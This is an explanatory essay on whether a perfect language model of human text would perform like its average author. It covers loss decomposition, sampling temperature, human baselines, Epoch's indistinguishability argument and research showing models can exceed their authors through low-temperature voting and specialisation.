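# Could a language model trained on human text match the average human? The gap between found text and controlled human data

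## The claim and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given what came before. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers make one by repeatedly adjusting a large neural network until it predicts text that people wrote. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes this text as all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and numerous websites.

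According to one argument, a perfect model of human text would perform roughly like an average human. People wrote the text, so the model would continue any passage as people would, producing each continuation as often as they do. Wherever people do a task in the text, the model would therefore do it as well as they did, mistakes included. Some people go further and conclude that better training can bring a model up to that level and no higher.

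The argument is more complicated than it sounds because "the average human" can mean at least three things, and a model's probabilities differ from the text sampled from them.

### How a language model works

Software splits a sentence such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" into tokens, the words or parts of words that the model predicts. The list of possible tokens is fixed in advance; *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) mentions a list of 128,000. For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token. At each position, the model uses the tokens so far to estimate the probability of each token on the list coming next.

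Suppose that of every 100 writers who have written "The capital of Australia is", 80 continue with "Canberra", 15 with "Sydney" and 5 with "Melbourne". Training scores the model by its surprise at each token that comes next, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the model gave "Canberra" 80% and "Sydney" 15%, its surprise is 0.32 bits when "Canberra" comes next and 2.74 bits when "Sydney" does. The average surprise over the whole text is the cross-entropy loss, which training lowers through small changes to the network.

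The loss cannot fall to zero. A model whose probabilities match the writers exactly, at 80, 15 and 5%, still averages 0.88 bits at this position, because writers differ and five words do not reveal which writer is at work. That remainder is the irreducible loss. A worse model, with probabilities of 50, 40 and 10%, averages 1.16 bits. The extra 0.28 bits is the KL divergence, which is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. For true frequencies *p* and model probabilities *q*:

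cross-entropy loss = −Σ *p* log₂ *q* = irreducible loss(*p*) + KL divergence(*p*, *q*)

A perfect model of human text is one whose KL divergence is zero everywhere. No one has such a model or could build one of practical size. In *On the future of language models*, Cotton-Barratt (2023) distinguishes this ideal from the best model machine learning could produce from all existing text, and both from the models companies train, which he likens to an "inebriated" version of that best model.

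The loss does not measure truth. In the example, a model that gives "Sydney" no probability does worse than one that gives it 15%, because 15% of writers write "Sydney". Predicting how a text continues is also a different skill from doing the work the text records. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) notes that models are trained to predict the next token, not explicitly to do well at language tasks. It found that models were better than humans at this prediction, but it grants that people did not then regard them as better at tasks such as writing code.

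In an early, related claim, Mahoney (1999) treated human-level text prediction as proof of artificial intelligence. The proposed test was to compress English text with a language model, and a machine would pass at 1.3 bits per character or less. Tests of people's ability to predict text pointed to about that figure, and the best compression program of the time needed 1.87.

To get text out of a model, a second program draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the passage, runs the model again on the longer passage, and repeats. The writer Cleo Nardo, quoted in the discussion of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, calls the bare model "Static GPT" and the process of repeated drawing "Dynamic GPT", and warns against confusing them. The user has some control over the drawing through a setting called temperature. The drawing program raises each probability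 to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With the invented figures this gives:

| Next token | Share of writers | Drawn at temperature 1 | Drawn at 0.5 | Drawn near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 80% | 80% | 96% | 100% |
| Sydney | 15% | 15% | 3% | 0% |
| Melbourne | 5% | 5% | under 1% | 0% |

At temperature 1, the perfect model names the right city as often as the writers do. Lowering the temperature to near 0 makes the same model name the right city every time.

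Everything so far concerns base models, which are trained only to predict text. The assistants people use have also had post-training. Developers first train the base model on demonstrations of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of answers with the better one marked (preference optimisation), and often on tasks where a program checks the result and gives a reward (reinforcement learning). The order and mix of these methods vary.

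*Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of models whose developers release both the models and their training data, so the proportion used in each stage is known. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, the 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in its main stage and another 150 billion in a middle stage, compared with 45 billion in the family's post-training, which is less than 1% of the total. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the same recipe without the reinforcement learning. Its post-training used 2.1 million demonstrations, then 150,000 pairs of accepted and rejected answers, on topics including chat, mathematics and following instructions precisely.

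Post-training uses a small share of the tokens but can still change behaviour greatly, because it no longer scores the model on matching what people wrote. If raters or checking programs score "Canberra" higher, its probability should rise well past 80%, regardless of what the writers wrote. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions and lists three lines that start from one Olmo 3 base: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that applies reinforcement learning directly, with no demonstrations. The claim about average humans applies to the common base, and extending it to the three descendants would need further argument.

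### Three meanings of "the average human"

The argument yields an average over authors, which is the mean performance of the people who wrote the text, weighted by how much each wrote. Someone with ten thousand forum posts counts more than someone with ten, and someone who never publishes anything doesn't count at all. The average also changes with the passage being predicted. *On the future of language models* says that prediction depends on many possible people, "weighted by how likely those people were to be writing about the topic".

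In ordinary speech, "the average human" means something close to the median adult, the person in the middle if all adults were ranked by ability at the task. In research papers, it often refers instead to a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group on a test. The group usually consists of people the researchers recruited and paid.

A question about tax shows how far apart these can be. In the United States, each income tax rate applies only to the income inside its bracket. In 2024 the Tax Foundation, a tax policy group, had a polling firm ask American taxpayers how much of their income would face the 22% rate if they were in the 22% bracket. The right answer is "just some". NJBIA's *Poll finds most Americans misunderstand basic tax code concepts* reports that 48% got it right, 34% got it wrong and 18% did not know, so the median taxpayer narrowly fails this question. According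 to *Measuring Tax Literacy in a Politically Charged Climate*, a 2021 survey also found that most Americans believed the marginal rate applied to all income.

Even this median depends on whom the pollsters count. Callaway, McBride and colleagues, in *National Tax Literacy Poll*, found that 66% of people with household incomes between $100,000 and $149,999 understood tax brackets, against 28% of those below $25,000. The polling firm polled 2,767 people and weighted their answers to resemble the population. Callaway and colleagues analysed only the 2,064 who had answered every question, and did not weight their answers. In that group, 57% had at least a four-year college degree.

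The people who write about tax brackets are yet another population. We have no poll of them, but much of the text must come from tax agencies, accountants, teachers and journalists, who know the answer or look it up. The mistake appears in their writing too, often because they are correcting it. CBS News, for instance, reported that about a third of those polled believed their top rate applied to everything they earned, and then explained how brackets work. Forums and comment sections also include people who hold the mistaken belief. A perfect model of this text would still probably answer the bracket question correctly far more than 48% of the time. If so, it would match the people who wrote the text while beating the median taxpayer.

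A paid test-taker's score depends on whom the researchers hire. Crowdworkers would probably score near the poll result, and tax accountants near 100%. Some benchmarks have no human baseline. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), which tests whether models can calculate a complete tax return, instead compares them with conventional tax software, whose score counts as 100%.

Hendrycks and colleagues give figures that show the same problem. Their test has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, each with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Workers without special training, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, scored 34.5%. The paper estimates that experts would score 89.8%, based on the 95th percentile of real exam-takers where such data existed and on educated guesses elsewhere. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year, scored 43.9%, which is higher than the Mechanical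 Turk workers' score but less than half the expert estimate.

Later baselines differ just as much in who took part. *TASE* (2025), a test of fine-grained language tasks, uses three university-educated native speakers per language to represent general human competence. *AwarenessBench* (2026) uses 36 people, split equally between high-school students, doctoral students and IT engineers. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models with professionals who had at least 4 years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average, and who had to pass an interview and a quiz before joining. A claim of "human level" performance is therefore much stronger on *GDPval* than on *TASE*. For this reason, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires any report with a human baseline to state how many people took part, their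 qualifications and how the researchers recruited them.

### Found text and controlled human data

Found text is text that people wrote for their own purposes and someone else later collected. The author chose the task, such as explaining brackets to clients, winning an argument or finishing a homework assignment. The participants are whoever wrote something where a collector could reach it. The record holds little besides the words. What the author knew, looked up or did before writing is hidden context, and it reaches the model only where the author mentioned it. The great advantage of found text is its quantity, since almost any collection will serve. *Process vs. Product* makes this point about human-written text in general.

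Controlled human data, unlike found text, comes from studies in which researchers decide in advance on the task, the participants and what to record. *GAIN* (2026), for example, studies decisions in which a goal conflicts with a rule. Its researchers wrote 1,200 scenarios and recruited crowdworkers aged 23 or older with work experience, excluding students and full-time homemakers. Seven people judged each scenario, for a total of 8,400 decisions. They received the same instructions as the models and chose whether to comply with the rule, deviate from it or pass the decision upward. To catch workers who were not paying attention, the researchers included dummy scenarios that told them which button to press.

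Researchers can also control the conditions in which participants work. Participants in *AwarenessBench* could use pen and paper, calculators and electronic dictionaries, but no search engines or chatbots, so a reader knows what help they had. A reader of found text almost never knows this. Control is a matter of degree, though. The decisions in *GAIN* show which button a worker pressed but not the reasoning behind it.

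In the tax example, the poll is controlled human data because it asked fixed questions of people whose age, income and education were known. The Tax Foundation's articles about the poll are found text, written by specialists for readers who want to understand taxes. A model trained on the articles learns how specialists write about the public's mistakes, while one trained on the 2,767 sets of answers would learn how often the public makes them.

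### Who holds the claim and who denies it

Cotton-Barratt argues that base models naturally approach roughly human level because they emulate what humans write, and that it is a mistake to project their past progress far beyond that level. David Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, also argue that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level" but is unlikely, on its own, to exceed human intelligence.

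*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* answers "No", arguing that the world people write about shapes the text as much as the people do. *The Limit of Language Models* rejects the idea that a model is limited to the ability of either the median or the most capable contributor to its training text.

None of these authors puts the limit at the average human. Cotton-Barratt expects progress to slow near "(peak) human performance", which is well above all three averages. The idea of a limit at the average comes from the narrower argument about a perfect model, which holds only for text sampled at temperature 1.

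## Why a perfect model of human text would perform like its authors

If a model's KL divergence from human text is zero, nobody can tell its text apart from text by the people it imitates. The model must then do whatever the text shows people doing as well as they do it. The first claim follows mathematically, but the second needs more care, partly because the text comes from many people who differ in ability.

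### Why no judge could tell the texts apart

Writing log₂ *q* as log₂ *p* − log₂ (*p*/*q*) in the formula for the cross-entropy loss, H(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *q*, separates the irreducible loss from the KL divergence:

H(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* + Σ *p* log₂ (*p*/*q*) = H(*p*) + D(*p*‖*q*)

H(*p*) is the entropy of the text, or irreducible loss. Changing the model doesn't affect it, because it doesn't contain *q*. D(*p*‖*q*) is the KL divergence, which is minus the average of log₂ (*q*/*p*). It can't be negative. Because the logarithm curves downwards, that average is at most the logarithm of the average of *q*/*p*, which is at most log₂ 1, or zero. D is zero only when *q* equals *p* for every token, so a model with the lowest possible loss has the writers' probabilities.

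The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A model that exactly matches the writers' probabilities at every token therefore also matches their probability for every sentence, essay and book.

Now suppose that a judge reads a stream of text, equally likely to come from people or from a model, and has to say which. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, a report for the research institute Epoch, use a standard statistical procedure for this, the sequential likelihood-ratio test. An ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities. At each token, the judge divides the probability that people would write it by the probability that the model would, and multiplies the odds by the result. The worse model in the example about Australia's capital gave "Canberra" only 50%, which produces these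 ratios:

| Next token | Writers | Worse model | Odds of "human" multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Sydney | 15% | 40% | 0.375 |
| Melbourne | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |

A single "Sydney" is evidence that the model wrote the text, but people write "Sydney" too, so the judge keeps reading. If people are writing the text, the log odds in favor of a human author rise by an average of 0.28 bits at each position like this one. This is the KL divergence from before, so the KL divergence is also the rate at which an ideal judge gathers evidence.

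The judge stops once the odds reach a level fixed in advance. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024), an essay explaining Epoch's method, uses odds of 10 to 1 and derives a rule of thumb that the number of tokens needed is about the logarithm of 10 divided by the KL divergence per token. Here, 3.32 bits divided by 0.28 gives about 12 positions. A judge who wanted to be 99% sure would need about 24. These are averages, and in any one test the odds rise and fall before reaching the chosen level. The rule also uses the same KL divergence for human and model text, although the divergence depends on which one the judge is reading. When the worse model writes the text, evidence accumulates at 0.33 bits per position. The two rates converge as the model improves.

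Halving the divergence doubles the amount of text the judge needs. For a perfect model, every ratio in the table would be 1, so the odds would still be even after a million tokens. More time or better tools would not help the judge, since there would be no difference to find.

This all assumes that the model generates text at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature changes the probabilities, and the judge can then identify even a perfect model because it names Canberra more often than the human authors do.

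### From identical text to equal competence

Barnett and Besiroglu sum up the next step as "indistinguishability implies competence". In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, the blog post that introduced the method, Barnett explains that if the model were worse than people at something, a judge could use the defect to tell them apart. Suppose the people who write about tax brackets get the rule right 85% of the time and the model gets it right 70% of the time. A judge who knows the rule could tell their texts apart by counting the mistakes. If no judge can tell the texts apart, no such difference exists.

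The same reasoning covers anything a judge can check from the text. Barnett and Besiroglu give software as an example. If a model can write long, new programs that resemble those on the code-sharing site GitHub in all relevant respects, including whether they compile, then it has learned basic programming, at least in a functional sense.

They conclude that an indistinguishable model is *at least* as competent as the people it copies. They need only this lower bound because they want to know how hard it would be to reach human level. For a perfect model, the argument also rules out doing better than those people. A model that got the tax rule right 95% of the time would make too few mistakes, and the same judge would catch it by the same count. So a perfect model sampled at temperature 1 does exactly as well on average as the people it copies. It also makes their mistakes where they would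 make them. If a passage opens like a confused beginner's forum post, the model continues it with the errors such a beginner would make.

One reader of Barnett's post asked why a certain loss should indicate human-level reasoning when people are much worse than language models at predicting the next token. Barnett replied that the method is about whether people can tell long outputs of a model from long outputs of a person, and has almost nothing to do with how well people predict tokens.

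A more serious limit is that zero divergence guarantees equal competence only at what a reader can check from the text. Another reader pointed out that most science requires looking at the world, and that no one can check whether an idea matches reality just by reading. Barnett agreed, saying that he wanted to predict when models could reason reliably over long texts, which is only part of doing science. The perfect model would write up experiments as scientists do, with plausible results in the right proportions, but without having run any. A judge could not detect this from the text alone, but could by repeating the experiments, because the scientists' reports would match the new results more often.

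### Models that are nearly perfect

No real model has a divergence of zero. Researchers at DeepMind led by Jordan Hoffmann published a formula in 2022, often called the Chinchilla scaling law, for how the loss falls as developers use more data and larger networks:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*M*^β

*N* is the number of adjustable values in the network, and *M* is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from several hundred training runs. *E* is the irreducible loss. The other two terms shrink as *N* and *M* grow but never reach zero, so by this formula a perfect model would require infinite computation. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore ask how close to perfect a model has to be.

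Barnett and Besiroglu use a measure they call k-performance, which is the average number of samples a judge needs to reliably tell the model from a human expert doing the same task. In their example, a chess model has a k-performance of 250 when the judge is a grandmaster. If each move counts as one sample, the grandmaster needs to see 250 moves on average to know that the player is not another grandmaster. Nearly all chess games are shorter than that, so the model is very hard to tell from a grandmaster in any one game, and they expect its competence to be "similar to or possibly greater than" a grandmaster's.

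Real judges do not know the exact probabilities, so they learn less from each token than an ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu represent this with a "slowdown" factor. With a factor of 10, a human judge moves the logarithm of the odds by a tenth of what the evidence justifies, and needs about 120 positions in the example above instead of the ideal judge's 12. They also describe judges who notice only some of the evidence. Someone looking at a generated picture may search for obvious flaws and miss a pattern in the pixels that would prove it was generated. A judge who notices a tenth of the evidence needs, on average, ten times as many positions, which is the same result as a slowdown factor of 10.

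Nobody knew how large the factor was. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool that followed the report, took it from a poll of Epoch's staff, with a median of 53 and 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure it. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would be rewarded for speed and for being right about as often as they claimed. Liu noted that the experimenters would need the true probability that people write a given phrase, which they have no good way to get if the phrase never appears in their collection of text. Liu suggested having volunteers distinguish between two language models instead, since both models' probabilities are available.

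Liu also made a rough estimate from *Human or Not?*, an online game from 2023 in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a program. They guessed correctly 60 to 70% of the time, after reading perhaps 30 to 50 tokens. Liu compared this with the evidence an ideal judge should have gathered and got a slowdown of 5 to 14, well below the median of Epoch's poll. I don't put much weight on this figure.

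OpenAI had not published the loss of GPT-4, one of several programs used in the game, so Liu had to work it out from the scaling law.

The slowdown matters for competence as well as for forecasting. A model can fool a human judge despite having many defects that an ideal judge would find, and a subtle error in a proof is easier to overlook than a clumsy sentence. Being indistinguishable from a human is therefore evidence of competence only to the extent that the judge can find defects. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this by letting the judge be arbitrarily strong, with tools and unlimited time.

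Even with a strong judge, a gap remains when the model's defects are rare. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, notes that a model might be nearly indistinguishable from a human most of the time but occasionally make an obvious error, as image generators did with badly drawn hands. Such an error violates the formulas' assumption that evidence arrives in small steps.

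In the chess example, suppose a model plays exactly like a grandmaster except that one move in 250, at random, is a blunder no grandmaster would make. Catching it takes about 250 moves on average, so its k-performance is roughly the one in the example. If it makes 40 moves in a game, it blunders in about 15% of its games and probably loses most of those, but the flaw adds less than 0.006 bits per move to the model's loss. A very small divergence can therefore produce noticeably different results, and only a divergence of exactly zero rules that out.

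### An upper bound on difficulty

Epoch's method gives an upper bound on the computation needed to build a competent system. If copying grandmasters for 250 moves takes a certain amount of computation, a grandmaster-level program needs no more than that. It may need far less, because a program can play well without playing like a person. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of Go, where a very strong program may be easy to distinguish from a human player. They suggest testing the method on noughts and crosses, chess and Go by comparing the bound with the computation that programs needed to master each game.

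Barnett and Besiroglu use the idea of copying people to put an upper bound on the compute needed to train a model. They do not claim that copying people gives the highest performance a model can reach.

Their estimates of the computation needed are now mainly of historical interest. They asked how much it would take to train a model to write scientific papers so well that a judge would need more than about one paper to tell it from a human. In his post, Barnett put his central estimate between 10^30 and 10^35 arithmetic operations using the methods of 2022, when the largest training runs used about 10^25. The results depended heavily on guesses, such as how much slower human judges are than ideal ones. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) reports that Epoch's tool gave 2033 as the median year for AI that transforms the economy, but 2076 when human judges were assumed to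 be only two to five times slower than ideal ones. More recent work has tried to avoid interpreting the loss at all. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly to the training budget.

### Objections to the method

Sempere called the approach "elegant" and recommended publication, but he was wary of the scaling law. It has several constants that researchers can adjust to fit past data, and he expected most of the uncertainty to be about whether the trend would continue.

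The irreducible loss is especially hard to estimate because nobody can observe it. Researchers extend the curve to models of infinite size to estimate it, then subtract it from the measured loss to get the KL divergence. In 2024 Epoch researchers reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph and found that the original formula did not fit. Convergence Analysis reports that their correction raised the irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82 in the units DeepMind used, an increase of about 0.19 bits per token. That is nearly as large as Liu's estimate of GPT-4's entire divergence, about 0.2 bits, which was based on the old formula. The correction changes the other constants too, so the divergence does not simply vanish, but it is hard to say how far a real model is from perfect.

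Several readers of Barnett's post objected that DeepMind had measured the loss on general internet text, while the forecast concerned scientific papers. Loss differs between kinds of text, and the rate at which it falls probably does too. One reader added that a model might keep lowering its average loss by getting better at text that has nothing to do with science. Barnett largely accepted this, saying that he had no scaling data for scientific text but would like some, and that he was offering a method more than a conclusion. Epoch AI calls its own estimates "highly speculative", partly for the same reason. The objection weakens the forecast but doesn't apply to a perfect model, because its divergence is zero on all the text it models, including scientific papers.

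The method also assumes that language is stationary (the chance of a phrase does not depend on where in the text a reader starts) and ergodic (one long enough sample has the same statistics as the whole). Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that real language is neither, but use the assumption as an approximation to turn an average loss into an amount of text. Sempere thought it reasonable but wondered about texts that contain new discoveries. A perfect model also avoids this problem, because its ratio is 1 at every token and no averaging is needed.

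A reader also objected that an important paper goes beyond all earlier papers, so a model that matches the earlier ones may only be good at restating what people already know. Barnett answered that he wanted to measure reliable thinking, and that models like GPT-3.5 could already produce new things, such as poems. This may be right, but it is a different argument, based on what models seem to learn in practice. The proof that a perfect model equals its authors applies only to the kinds of text the authors produce.

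### The average of several authors

This section has so far treated the authors as a single source of text. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) treat them as separate people and ask whether a model that imitates all of them can beat the best one. They first show (Proposition 1) that it cannot if it simply reproduces the probabilities it has learned.

They imagine *k* experts, a term that here covers anyone who contributes answers, good or bad. For each input *x*, such as a question or a chess position, expert *i* gives output *y* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*). An expert picked at random, with equal chances, answers each input in the training data. The frequencies in the data are then the plain average of the experts' probabilities:

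*f̄*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*)

The model has unlimited data and can take any form, so nothing prevents a perfect fit. By the decomposition above, the model with the lowest loss has exactly the probabilities *f̄*. Zhang and colleagues then give every output a reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and write *R* for the average reward. Since an average reward is a sum of rewards weighted by probabilities, averaging the experts' probabilities also averages their rewards:

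*R*(*f̄*) = (1/*k*) Σ *R*(*f*ᵢ) ≤ the highest *R*(*f*ᵢ)

That is the whole proof. An average can't be higher than the largest number in it.

Three authors answer the same 100 questions. One gets 90% right, another 60% and the third 30%. A perfect model of their answers, sampled at temperature 1, does as well as copying the answer of a randomly chosen author for each question. It scores (90 + 60 + 30)/3, or 60%, no matter which questions each author got right. Even if the weakest author knew all ten answers that the best one missed, the score would be the same, because at temperature 1 the model gives wrong answers as often as the authors did.

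A model that matches its authors' average may still do better or worse than most of them. If three authors scored 90%, 30% and 30%, the model would score 50% and beat two of them. If they scored 90%, 90% and 30%, it would score 70% and lose to two. The proposition also depends on sampling at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues trained chess models that, at low temperatures, outplayed every player in their training data.

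Zhang and colleagues list three simplifying assumptions behind their setting:

- All authors face the same inputs.
- Every input has some chance of occurring in the training data.
- The authors carry equal weight.

Web text violates all three. People choose what to write about, so accountants write much of the text on tax and few of them write about heart surgery. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) finds that a model can combine the knowledge of specialists if they mostly write within their own expertise. The model would then perform much better than the average writer, because on each subject it imitates the people who write about that subject.

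Many questions appear nowhere on the web, and the loss doesn't constrain how a model answers them. Two models could both have zero divergence on all existing text and still answer a new question differently, one well and one badly. The proposition doesn't determine which of them a developer would get.

Some authors also write far more than others. If the 90% author above had written eight of every ten answers and the other two authors one each, the model would score 81%. Fixed weights like these change the average but cannot raise it above the best author's score. A model can beat its best author if the weights vary by question, so that the authors who know the answer write most of the replies. Zhang and colleagues mention that unequal weighting might let a model beat its best expert, but leave the analysis to later work.

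## Whether the authors' average is a ceiling

A perfect model is sure to match its authors' average only at temperature 1. Near temperature 0, it gives only the most common answer, as if the authors had voted on each question.

### Low temperature as a vote

On a question with two possible answers, a perfect model near temperature 0 always gives the answer that most authors would give. It is right every time if 60% of authors are right, and wrong every time if only 40% are because most share a misconception.

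| Authors who are right | Model right at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 0% |

The model can therefore score above or below the authors' average. Suppose a test has 70 questions that 60% of authors get right and 30 that 40% get right. The model matches the authors' average of 54% at temperature 1 and scores 70% near temperature 0. If the test instead has 30 of the easier questions and 70 of the harder ones, the same change in temperature lowers the model's score from 46% to 30%.

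Both cases occur in surveys about tax brackets. In the Tax Foundation's poll, the right answer was the most common one, so a perfect model of those answers would always be right near temperature 0. At the same temperature, a perfect model of the 2021 survey, in which most people were wrong, would always be wrong.

In practice the vote is over tokens, which can distort it. Suppose 60% of authors know that only part of the income faces the higher rate, but 20% begin their answer with "Just", 20% with "Only" and 20% with "Part". If the other 40% all begin with "All", the model starts with "All" and gives the wrong answer. Users can avoid this by drawing many complete answers and taking the most common conclusion.

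### When the vote beats the best author

Beating the average author is much easier than beating the best one, which Zhang and colleagues call transcendence. If the three authors from the earlier example, who get 90%, 60% and 30% of questions right, make their mistakes independently and every question has two possible answers, their majority answer is right 67% of the time. That is above their average of 60% but far below the best author's 90%. With three authors who each get 70% right, the majority would be right 78% of the time, and with 101 authors who each get 60% right, about 98%.

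Zhang and colleagues prove (Proposition 2) that a model beats its best author at all sufficiently low temperatures exactly when always giving the most common answer would beat that author. As the temperature approaches 0, the model's probability of giving the most common answer approaches 1, split equally if there are ties. Its average reward therefore approaches the reward for always giving that answer. If that reward is higher than the best author's, the model's average reward is also higher once the temperature is low enough.

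This leaves open whether the most common answers are correct. Proposition 3 covers a single author who knows every answer but is careless, choosing at random with probability *ρ* and otherwise answering correctly. With four options and *ρ* = 0.4, the author gives the right answer 70% of the time and each wrong one 10%. A model of this author is always right near temperature 0. The same holds for any *ρ* below 1, because random choices don't favour any particular wrong answer.

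Proposition 4 concerns several specialists, each always right in one area and guessing at random elsewhere. With ten specialists, four options per question and a test that covers their areas equally, each specialist scores 32.5%, and so does the model at temperature 1. On every question, one specialist knows the answer and the other nine guess, so the model gives the right answer a probability of 32.5% and each wrong one 22.5%. Near temperature 0, it almost always picks the most probable answer and scores 100%. The test has to cover at least two areas for the model to beat every specialist, because a specialist tested only on their own area would also score 100%.

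The vote can even select an answer that no author favours. In an example similar to one from Zhang and colleagues, two authors each give the right answer 40% of the time and a wrong answer 60% of the time, but their wrong answers differ. In their average, the right answer has 40% and each wrong answer has 30%, so the vote selects the right answer.

Propositions 3 and 4 assume that people who don't know the answer guess at random. But people who don't know the capital of Australia tend to say Sydney. If the nine non-specialists in Proposition 4 all gave the same wrong answer, they would outvote the specialist.

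### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess, where ratings measure skill. Their data came from about a billion games played on Lichess, a free chess server, between January and October 2023. They trained language models with 50 million parameters on the written records of these games, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the records one character at a time. They received the moves and results, but not the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

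Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. The researchers had rated these levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by having them play on Lichess against programs that imitate human players. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

Some models played better than the players they learned from, but only at low temperatures. At temperature 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 takes about 95% of the points against one rated 1000. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

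Much of the gain came from a small number of positions. For the model capped at 1000, the researchers compared the moves it chose at temperature 0.001 with moves sampled at temperature 1 from the same positions. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder, but different players make different blunders, so a blunder is rarely the most common choice. Even at the lower temperature, the model chose Stockfish's top move only 30% of the time, up from 23% at temperature 1.

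"Vote" is a loose description. After about move 16, most positions occur only once in the data, so the model has no group of players' moves to count and must generalise from similar positions. The researchers mapped the network's internal states and found that it distinguished positions by which side was winning, which suggests that it can generalise in this way.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because random mistakes roughly account for the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not for the gap between 1500 and 2000. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, they found that players' moves varied less as the cap rose. This fits their explanation, but the evidence covers only three caps and mostly the opening and the endgame. Alternatively, a network of this size, playing without a board, may be unable to get much beyond 1500 whatever games it learns from.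 Training larger networks on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

The researchers also varied the temperature of several general language models on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, and scores improved at lower temperatures. But they did not compare these models with the people who wrote their training text, so the result supports only the idea that low temperature removes errors. They say their work gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

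### When authors write about what they know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* tests the vote on facts. The researchers invented a network of facts about fictional entities and simulated authors who each had only some of them right. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on what the simulated authors wrote. With 100 authors who each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0 and close to 20% at temperature 1. The researchers made the simulated authors' mistakes random, and they note that real people often share mistakes.

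Even at temperature 1, a model can beat its best author if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose two authors, *a* and *b*, earn average rewards *r*ₐ and *r*_b on a question and write shares *g*ₐ and *g*_b of the text about it. A perfect model's reward on that question is then:

*g*ₐ*r*ₐ + *g*_b*r*_b = (*r*ₐ + *r*_b)/2 + (*g*ₐ − *g*_b)(*r*ₐ − *r*_b)/2

The first term on the right is the authors' plain average. The second is positive when the better author writes more of the text. According to the paper's Theorem 2.1, the model can beat both authors only if the second term is positive on average over the test.

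Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions and 30% of tax questions right, and an accountant the reverse. Each scores 60% on a test split equally between the two subjects. A model trained on their text and sampled at temperature 1 scores 78% if each wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, but only 42%, worse than either of them, if each wrote 80% of the text on the other's subject.

The experiment varied how closely the simulated authors kept to their own subjects. When there were enough authors and they kept closely to their subjects, the model was highly accurate even though each author knew only a small fraction of the facts.

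### Cunningham's five mechanisms

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) puts voting and specialisation into a wider model. In the model, people learn the answers to some questions from the world, infer others and write some of these answers down. A computer learns to predict what they wrote, then answers new questions. Cunningham finds five ways the computer can do better than the people.

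A language model could exceed the authors' average in two ways. First, combining people's answers reduces random error. If two people estimate a quantity of 100 as 80 and 130, they are off by 25 on average, but the mean of their guesses is off by only 5. Cunningham's computer removes random error by averaging numbers, and a language model near temperature 0 does so by picking the most common answer. Second, specialists write about their own subjects, so a language model answers questions about water like a hydrologist. This can also make it less accurate, because it answers questions about astrology like an astrologer.

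Interpolation combines what different people know. Suppose there are three unknown numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. Ann knows that *x* + *y* + *z* = 10 and *x* − *y* + *z* = 4, so she can work out only *y*. Ben knows that *x* + *y* + *z* = 10 and *x* + *y* − *z* = 6, so he can work out only *z*. Neither can find *x* − *y* − *z*. A computer trained on what both wrote can, because the equations together give *x* = 5, *y* = 3 and *z* = 2, so the answer is 0. Cunningham suggests translation between two languages that no one person speaks as a real example, though he had not found a confirmed case. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* studies the same effect using questions that require two facts, where no simulated author knows both.

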